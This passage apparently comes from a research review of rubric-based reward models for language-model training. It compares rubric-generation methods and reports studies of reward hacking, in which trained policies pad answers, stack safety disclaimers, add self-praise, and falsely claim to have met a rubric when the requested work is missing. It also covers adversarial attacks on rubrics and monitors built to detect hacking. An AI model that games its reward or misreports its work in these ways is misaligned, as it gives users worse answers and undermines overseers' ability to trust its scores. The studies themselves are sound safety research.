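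Skalnes and colleagues ran a more demanding test with recent models. They took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had it edit each answer to meet every item in a model-written rubric. If the rubric captured what physicians want, the edited answers should also have met more of the physicians' criteria. Answers edited to fit Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics met no more of the physicians' criteria than before, and those edited to fit Opus 5's rubrics met slightly more.

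Edits that made the answers fail the model-written rubrics substantially lowered the answers' scores on the physicians' rubrics. These models can therefore write criteria that detect when a good answer has got worse, but the criteria give a strong policy little guidance on how to improve.

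## Criteria that are learned from comparisons or revised during training

A criterion that every good response meets can't help a policy improve, so several groups derive criteria from the differences between responses. Some write the criteria once, some revise them over several rounds before training, and a few keep changing them while the policy trains. Most of these methods outperform rubrics written from the prompt alone, but fixed rubrics that a model wrote after seeing sample responses are harder to outperform.

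### Asking why one response won

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini prompts from existing preference data, along with the responses to each and labels showing which was better. The model listed each prompt's explicit demands as "hard rules", noted what made the better response better, and restated each difference as a general "principle". For example, if a user asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule and the use of original expressions is a principle.

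A model then judged the responses with the new rubric, and the researchers kept only the comparisons where its choice matched the label. They used these to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and one to judge pairs of responses with it. The pair, called Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% accuracy over ten sets of comparisons, against 57.7% for Qwen3-8B without this training. But GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had produced the training data, scored 71.3% with prompting alone. The training seems to have transferred their ability to a smaller model without improving on it, although a majority vote of five judgments raised Rubric-RM to 73.0%.

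Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *CDRRM* that rubrics like these contain a lot of padding. When they removed a few criteria from each training rubric, the judge's accuracy changed by less than half a point. In their method, a 235-billion-parameter model first describes each response separately on the qualities that matter for the prompt, and must quote the words that support each remark. It then writes a short rubric to explain the difference between the two descriptions, and the label check follows.

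They trained Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from 3,000 of these examples. An untrained judge using its rubrics averaged 85.8% over three benchmarks, compared with 79.0% when the large model had written the training rubrics in one step and 76.4% with no rubric. This is good evidence for studying the responses closely before writing the criteria. However, CDRRM's rubric writer sees both responses whenever it writes a rubric, while Rubric-RM's sees only the prompt.

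### Criteria that only justify the label

Any two responses differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with why someone preferred one. Suppose Sam prefers Reply B to Reply A because B gives the date. If A opens with a pleasantry and B doesn't, the criterion "doesn't open with a pleasantry" also matches Sam's preference. It would pass the label check, and a policy trained on it would learn to be curt.

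In one of CDRRM's published examples, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. The preferred response is one short paragraph, and the other is a long report with headings that breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric requires the summary to be complete and to have no headings or bullet points that the user didn't request. The first rule is a fair criticism of the long report. The second generalizes from an incidental difference between these two responses, since many good executive summaries have headings. Neither rule requires the description of the company to be true.

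The label check is a weak defence because an uninformative rubric would still pass about half the time, and the judge may pick the labelled response for reasons unrelated to the rubric. The labels can also be wrong. In OpenRubrics, two reward models chose the winners for the science and medical prompts, so a criterion may end up justifying a reward model's bias. A stricter check would apply the rubric to new responses to the same prompt, ranked by people who hadn't seen the rubric.

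OpenRubrics limits the problem. Its principles can't mention the topic or any particular fact, and the model trained to write its rubrics isn't given the responses, so it can't tailor a rule to the winning one. But the ban on particular facts removes some of the most useful criteria. For the question about sodium bicarbonate, a principle could say that the dose must be safe but not that it should be about 150 mEq, so the judge has to supply that figure itself.

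CDRRM's rubric writer might first work out which response is better and then write criteria that favour it. The judge's high accuracy would then come partly from the writer's verdict. A rubric tied to two responses is also hard to use in GRPO, because 16 responses form 120 pairs, and each pair could have a different rubric. Liu, Yang and colleagues left policy training to future work.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turns

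Several of the OpenRubrics researchers went on to develop Rubric-ARM, which trains both models by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues treat the rubric as a "latent action". Nobody marks it as good or bad, and its reward depends only on what the judge does with it:

r = writer(prompt)

o = judge(prompt, A, B, r)

objective: maximise P(o = o*)

Here r is the rubric, o is the judge's choice between responses A and B, and o* is the labelled choice. After a warm-up on existing examples, one round of training goes as follows:

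1. The writer produces one rubric for each prompt in a portion of the data, and the system stores it.
2. GRPO trains the judge on the stored rubrics. The judge earns a reward for picking the labelled response, and another for working through every criterion before deciding.
3. The judge now stays fixed while the writer produces several new rubrics for each prompt. The judge uses each rubric once. The rubric earns 1 if the judge picks the labelled response and 0 otherwise, and GRPO makes the successful rubrics more probable.

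If the judge is right with three of four rubrics, the writer learns to avoid the fourth. If the judge is right with all four, every rubric gets the same reward, so the writer learns nothing, even if some of the rubrics are poor.

Xu and colleagues train the judge first because a weak judge gives the writer a noisy signal. Training the writer first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. They also offer a proof that the writer's training signal is noisier than the judge's, but its main assumption restates its conclusion, so the experiment is better evidence.

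The 74.8% was higher than the scores of Rubric-RM and the two prompted models on the same ten sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher, at 78.5%, without special training. Since Rubric-ARM's writer sees only the prompt, it can't write a rule to fit the preferred response, but it can still pick up biases of the whole dataset. If the labels tend to favour long responses, for example, rubrics that call for thoroughness will earn more reward.

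### Splitting criteria until they separate responses

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a rubric can make a judge much worse. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the right response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with one it had written from the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent. PPE is a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbots' responses.

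| Rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

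Showing the rubric writer eight sample responses raised GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench above its score without a rubric. In the other three columns, the judge's score also rose but stayed slightly below its score without a rubric.

The full method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), starts from the rubric written with sample responses. If more than two of the eight samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, both "as soon as possible" and "by Friday" meet the criterion "Says when the repair should happen", so a narrower criterion would name Friday. RRD then removes criteria that overlap and any that favour responses from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over GPT-4o's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

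The filter based on the weak model could remove good criteria. If Llama asked for the missing interest rate in the savings question and GPT-4o guessed one, RRD would discard "asks for the interest rate". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and suggest turning it off in those cases.

They also show how much overlap can cost, by deriving an upper limit on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong response. For m equally good criteria with equal weights, the limit is:

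P(wrong) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here μ is how strongly each criterion favors the better response on average, σ is the noise in its verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. Suppose μ is half σ. If the noise is uncorrelated (ρ = 0), going from 10 criteria to 20 lowers the limit from 29% to 8%. If ρ is 0.3, the same increase lowers it only from 71% to 69%.

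RRD's best version therefore gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree, and it can estimate this agreement without labels. This only partly corrects the double counting, because under its formula two criteria that always agree together still get about 1.4 times the weight of one independent criterion. They would get twice the weight if all criteria counted equally.

The source of the sample responses mattered more than the weights. The best version scored 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Since JudgeBench's questions have right answers, Gemini's responses probably served in part as reference answers. That explanation is less likely for the gain on PPE, which consists of people's preferences in ordinary conversations.

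RRD also helped in policy training. Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on BiGGen Bench before training, 79.2% after training with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote once from sample responses, and 82.8% after training with RRD's rubrics. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, 66.9% and 71.1% under the same three conditions. GPT-4o wrote both sets of rubrics, and both drew on sample responses, so the comparison is a fairly strong test of whether revising a rubric helps.

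### Comparing excellent responses

According to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model's mistakes matter most among the best responses. In the classic method, ideal training would multiply each response's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and a larger β penalizes drift more strongly.

Suppose the starting model's responses are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. By the paper's formula, a policy trained with a perfect reward model beats the starting model 90.0% of the time. If the reward model ranks the worst half of the responses in reverse order, the win rate falls only to 89.8%, because the trained policy hardly ever writes those responses. If the reward model reverses the best half instead, the win rate falls to 59.5%.

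The researchers therefore want criteria that separate excellent responses from merely good ones. In each round, they score a pool of responses with the current rubric, take the top two, and have GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes them and add or change criteria to reflect the difference. In one medical example, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for mentioning that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis.

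Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from different stages of this process. The table shows the win rate against Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. HealthBench is the more independent test because it uses physicians' criteria.

| Training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong responses | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Rubric written from the prompt | 21.7% | 30.0% |
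| Revised after comparing two weaker responses | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Revised after comparing two strong responses | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Revised after four comparisons of strong, varied responses | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Comparing weaker responses helped very little, which supports the theory. In the first row, imitating a better model's responses did no better on HealthBench than using the original rubric, which suggests that the gain isn't simply due to having those responses.

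Even the best revised rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on only 49.2% of pairs of strong responses, compared with 40.3% for the original rubric. Both figures count ties as errors, so many of the failures may be ties rather than wrong choices.

*Chasing the Tail* makes all its rubric revisions before training, using responses from models stronger than the policy. If the policy later develops a new fault, the rubric stays the same. Xu and colleagues nonetheless list the paper among methods that draw on the policy's own responses while it trains.

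### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Comparing strong responses can't reveal a fault that none of them has. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, use a language model to produce such faults deliberately, so that they can repair the rubric before training. Each round has three steps:

1. An attacker model writes a response meant to pass every criterion while failing the user, and names the defect.
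2. One judge checks that the response really does get full marks. Another confirms that the defect is present and serious.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact.

For the landlord prompt, an attacker could write the email with the invented phone calls, and the repaired checklist would then include an item on invented facts. But the attacker, like the rubric's author, can't foresee every error.

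The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change. It uses only prompting. The table compares the loop's rubrics with others on existing preference pairs, in percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics except Rubric-ARM's, and GPT-4.1 mini checked every criterion.

| Rubric | JudgeBench, reasoning | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, safety | RewardBench, difficult chat | Average of nine sets |
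|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt | 53.7 | 77.6 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| TICK checklist | 58.4 | 72.1 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| RRD, equal weights | 67.8 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 69.7 | 72.1 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 68.1 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Rubric-ARM's writer | 58.7 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 68.5 |
| RubricArmor | 67.1 | 86.2 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 77.1 |

RubricArmor has the best average and is the only method in the table that improves on the plain rubric in all nine sets. The average fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and was 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

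The model that writes the rubric matters more than the attacks, however. A model that can solve JudgeBench's questions can put the answers in the rubric. On JudgeBench as a whole, attacks raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics scored 83.5% without attacks and gained only 4 points from them. GLM-5.1's rubrics scored 85.4% without attacks and gained less than 1 point.

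The scoring of ties may help explain the 13-point drop in Shen and colleagues' study. Rubrics written from the prompt alone scored 42.9% in that study, compared with about 62% in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' study, which gave half credit for ties. If Shen and colleagues counted ties as errors, coarse criteria that both responses meet could account for much of the drop, and for an accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The two studies also used different models, so ties are only part of the likely explanation.

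Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, but the margins were sometimes small. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% before training to 30.2% with plain rubrics, 31.9% with *Chasing the Tail* and 33.6% with RubricArmor. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, the corresponding figures were 40.0%, 41.7%, 41.9% and 42.4%.

### Against a good rubric that stays the same

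Zhang and colleagues compared their revised rubrics mostly with rubrics written from the prompt alone, which are a weak baseline. Shen and colleagues later tested Zhang's method, *Chasing the Tail*, against rubrics that a model wrote once from sample responses. The method scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher in the four judging tests. In policy training, it scored 0.6 points lower with Qwen3-4B and 0.4 points higher with Llama. Most of its original advantage may therefore come from showing the rubric writer good responses, which doesn't require repeated revision.

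RRD beat the same unchanged rubrics by 5 to 9 points in the judging tests and by about 4 in policy training. But it did worse than *Chasing the Tail* in the RubricArmor study, which used RRD with equal weights. Each of these methods ranks first in the study that introduced it, and no independent test has yet settled their order.

RLCF is another demanding comparison because its checklists also came from sample responses and never changed. The table shows results, in percentages, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after DPO with labels from each source. Xu and colleagues collected the figures.

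| Source of labels | IFEval, average | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, style-corrected | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 |

The learned methods were better at general conversation, where RLCF had been weakest. RLCF's published score on InFoBench is still the highest, though it scored only 81.5% when researchers reran the test for the newer work. The methods also use different judges. RLCF prompts a 72-billion-parameter model, while the other two train an 8-billion-parameter one. The table therefore shows that the complete systems improved, but it doesn't show that learned criteria caused the improvement.

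No policy-training experiment has compared CDRRM with either kind of fixed rubric. RubricArmor outperformed two types of fixed checklist, but both were written from the prompt without sample responses. The main comparisons for RRD, *Chasing the Tail* and RubricArmor also omit human-written rubrics, which gave judges a very large advantage in *RubricBench*.

### Changing criteria while the policy trains

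All the rubrics described so far are finished before the policy starts training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues point out in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) that such rubrics mostly describe what a good response contains and include little about what it should avoid. Their method, OnlineRubrics, compares pairs of candidate responses during training and turns the differences into new criteria.

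In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses get full marks, although one adds an unnecessary remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate. Comparing them could produce a criterion against irrelevant detail, which would favor the shorter response. But that response wrongly says the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, when sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

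Xu and colleagues compare policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including one trained with OnlineRubrics. That policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 55.0%, the highest in the comparison, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. This suggests that its responses became much longer, which is surprising for a method meant to catch unnecessary material. On Arena-Hard, without a correction for style, the policy improved from 51.3% to 56.5%.

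*DR Tulu* (2025) applies "evolving rubrics" to a research agent that searches the web, opens pages, and must cite a retrieved passage for every nontrivial claim. Developers have good reason to change the rubric during training on tasks like this, because someone who writes it beforehand may not know what the searches will find. In the landlord email task, by contrast, the prompt contains all the necessary facts.

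Comparing the policy's own responses misses faults that all of them share. If every reply to the landlord prompt invents a phone call, the comparison won't lead to a criterion about it. Responses from another model or a deliberate attack could expose the fault. New criteria can also justify an arbitrary preference, as they can when a model explains an existing label, and the policy then trains on them immediately.

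GRPO still works when the rubric changes during training, provided that the same version scores every response in a group, but progress becomes harder to measure. Suppose all the landlord replies meet four equally weighted criteria, so the average reward is 1.0. A developer adds a fifth criterion about invented facts, and half the replies fail it. The average reward drops to 0.9, even though the replies haven't changed.

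Comparisons between methods have the same problem even when each rubric stays fixed. Shen and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's reward rose by about 160% during training with RRD, compared with 10–20% for earlier kinds of rubric. Those percentages seem to be based on scoring each policy with its own rubric. If the maximum reward is 1, a reward that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 25%, while one that starts at 0.3 can more than triple. On BiGGen Bench, which uses the same criteria for every policy, RRD led the unchanged rubrics by 3.6 points.

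Revising rubrics during training also makes auditing harder. If a developer revises 2,000 rubrics ten times each, an auditor who wants to know why the policy learned a behavior may have to search 20,000 revised versions for the one that rewarded it. Developers can make this search easier by saving each version with the training step at which it took effect. They can also regularly score the policy with a fixed rubric that is not used to compute the reward.

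## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a rubric

A gap in a rubric can do serious harm in training even if it barely lowers a judge's accuracy on a benchmark, because the policy earns reward only for the listed items. If the policy can do better on a listed item by getting worse at an unlisted one, GRPO will make it do so more often with every step.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this incentive before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3). An answer could therefore gain about 6 points by dropping its key advice and naming one more item.

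### One judge for training and three for checking

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rising rubric score can mislead. The judge may credit criteria that the response didn't meet, which a better judge would fix. Even with a better judge, though, a response may meet the criteria and still be worse as a whole.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the responses against the same rubrics, without affecting the training. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of individual criteria in medicine and 76% in science, compared with 92% in both subjects for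 gpt-oss-120b.

Their main measure of judge failure is the exploitation rate. It covers criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit 25 training steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Subject and training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
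| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% figure excludes credits the policy already had, so it doesn't mean that most of the reward was false. Once a policy has learned the easy criteria, a larger share of its new credits will be errors. Still, the later training was largely wasted. In medicine, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising. The same policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell back to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the policy reached 31.9% and stayed close to it.

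The panel is imperfect too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on a separate set of responses, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes.

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 credits because the training judge had accepted part of a compound criterion (36%), inferred something the response never stated (35%), or matched the general topic instead of the exact claim (29%). On the landlord email, a judge might pass "gives the date and asks for repair by Friday" on the date alone, read "urgent" as meaning Friday, or accept any mention of March. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, in nearly the same proportions.

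Some judges give credit for a criterion even after the content that met it has been deleted. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the generic remarks. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived, and the judge gave full credit to a response that only said guidelines differ between regions.

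A policy can also learn to persuade the judge with false claims. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric when the requested derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so GRPO had no differences in score to learn from on those prompts.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Having three large models mark every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. For each test prompt, the policy writes ten responses with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

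self-internalization gap = average of [ℓ(response | prompt) − ℓ(response | prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. At −0.3, a typical token is 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o mini's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. But the practical benefit of using the gap was small. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the peak of the training judge's score lost at most 1.8 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with at most 0.13 for stopping at the gap's peak. The gap also can't be used to detect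 a bad rubric, because its target is the responses written with that rubric.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubrics themselves by testing the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel of three models compared its responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated each response from 1 to 7.

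| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' contents suggest why. A language model sorted their 12,956 items by type, and 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults, including 3.6% for being correct. During training, the share of presence items that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

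Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence items tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence items met.

This is the most direct evidence that a rubric can have poor coverage even when a policy satisfies more of it. In *RubricBench*, a missing criterion made a judge pick the wrong one of two existing responses. Here, the policy produced worse responses because the rubrics barely mentioned accuracy or relevance. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easy, but nobody can list every way an answer can be wrong or long-winded.

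Training with the stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, made without the rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the drop in quality to adding up the criteria rather than to what they omit. The researchers scored a 4-billion-parameter policy on physicians' criteria held out of training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 after training on a weighted sum. It was 34.9 when they grouped the same training criteria, with the wording unchanged, and counted a group only if the response met every criterion in it. It was 36.7 when they trained on one overall score from a judge that read the whole list. Changing the aggregation therefore recovered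 about a third of the loss without adding any criteria.

Missing criteria probably explain some of the remaining two thirds. When asked about a baby with a fever, the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed a physicians' criterion that the referral shouldn't be buried in the text, but the training rubric had no criterion against that. Verbosity wasn't the whole problem, because a policy trained to write answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1.

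### Judges without the rubric have their own standards

Mahmoud and colleagues' "rubric-free" judges had criteria too. Their prompt named the first five qualities in the table and told them to rank a short, accurate response above a longer list with several errors. A policy whose responses have nearly tripled in length is likely to lose under those instructions. The judges also weren't given the facts that the rubric required, so they may have missed some of what the longer answers added. The experiment therefore compares prompt-specific rubrics with a short fixed rubric, and the judges using the fixed one found faults that the prompt-specific ones had left out.

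A general preference for long or short answers probably doesn't explain the result. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a general prompt and found no correlation above 0.011 between a judge's choices and the difference in length. Some judges favoured a response because of its position, but Mahmoud and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. However, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench scores only about 0.48 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

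The choice of judge can reverse the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared trained and untrained science policies without using a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained policy in 90.3% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical result is better supported because all three of their judges agreed on its direction, but their science ratings came from GPT-5.4 alone.

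The result also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench questions, the same medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Training on a judge's general preferences would not avoid the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists padding, stacked questions and formulaic openings among the habits that preference reward models wrongly reward.

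### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's weaknesses the policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they do know, because they planted the weakness themselves:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

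Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen habit in the response and 0 otherwise. The habits were using particular words, adding blessings, praising one's own answer and following a particular format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives only the combined reward, but the researchers can track its two parts separately. They count hacking as starting at the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the habit have both passed set thresholds.

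The policy exploited the bias in six of eight set-ups. The odds ratio in the table compares successful and unsuccessful responses from the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the habit was less common among successful responses.

| Task | Habit | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | format | 0.86 | 301 |
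| Health | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Habits that already accompanied good work tended to take over sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the work. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is worrying because these habits are also the hardest to recognise as tricks.

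Habits then spread faster when the policy could produce them more easily. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each habit directly, it produced three of them at least 95% of the time but the format only 66% of the time. The format spread slowly even when they doubled its bonus. Hacking also hurt performance on HealthBench. Training with the rubric score alone raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

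The researchers then built an agent to find the step where the hacking began, using the training logs without the separate scores. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, compared with 198 for a general coding agent using the same model. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three runs. A single self-congratulatory answer looks harmless, so a monitor has to compare early responses with late ones. All six test runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

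### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

A policy can learn a trick more easily if the trick earns reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward less predictable by randomly leaving out a share of the criteria, such as half, at each training step, while always keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the response meets. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, as GRPO requires. Tests always use the full rubric.

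Many rubrics contain general items such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy with the same bulleted summary on every prompt. Randomly leaving out each criterion half the time makes the reward for that summary less reliable. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. Both lead by 2 points on average, but the first response's lead is either 4 or 0, with a variance of 4, while the second's has a variance of 1. The training signal is noisier for the response that depends on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proven result.

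GPT-4o mini judged the policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them every 20 steps on two benchmarks with different rubrics. The table shows Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy, in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
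| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. In science, even the best version lost 16 points between its peak and step 600, so stopping at the right time would help more than dropout did. Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score late in training to 27.7, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

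The medical gains may be partly luck. A 4-billion-parameter policy had a late score of 23.2 when trained with all the criteria. Leaving out half the criteria, the only dropout set-up that the researchers ran twice, gave late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are larger and appear at both dropout rates.

Dropout works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Block dropout addresses this by removing similar criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Both block dropout runs scored lower than the stronger one.

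### Stronger judges and general criteria

A stronger judge deals with false credit more directly than dropout does. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy reached a higher peak on HealthBench and kept nearly all of its gain, whereas dropout left the peak in medicine almost unchanged. Dropout is cheaper because it needs no extra judging, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two remedies or tested whether dropout still helps when the training judge is strong.

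Neither remedy can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In an example from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to a response that placed Paris in Asia. A perfect judge would have given the same marks, and dropout would only have hidden some of the existing criteria. The researchers' attack-and-repair method adds the missing criterion before training. A general criterion such as "makes no false claims" would also have caught the error, as long as the judge recognized the claim as false.

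General criteria are easy to add, and RLCF already needed one to stop its policy from writing overviews. But one general item has little influence in a weighted sum. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics average about 26 items, so another item of average weight would be worth less than 4% of the reward, and a policy could make up for a false claim by adding two listed facts. The item needs a large weight or a gate to prevent that. Dropout would also leave the item out half the time, although Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that a future version could exempt criteria that must always count.
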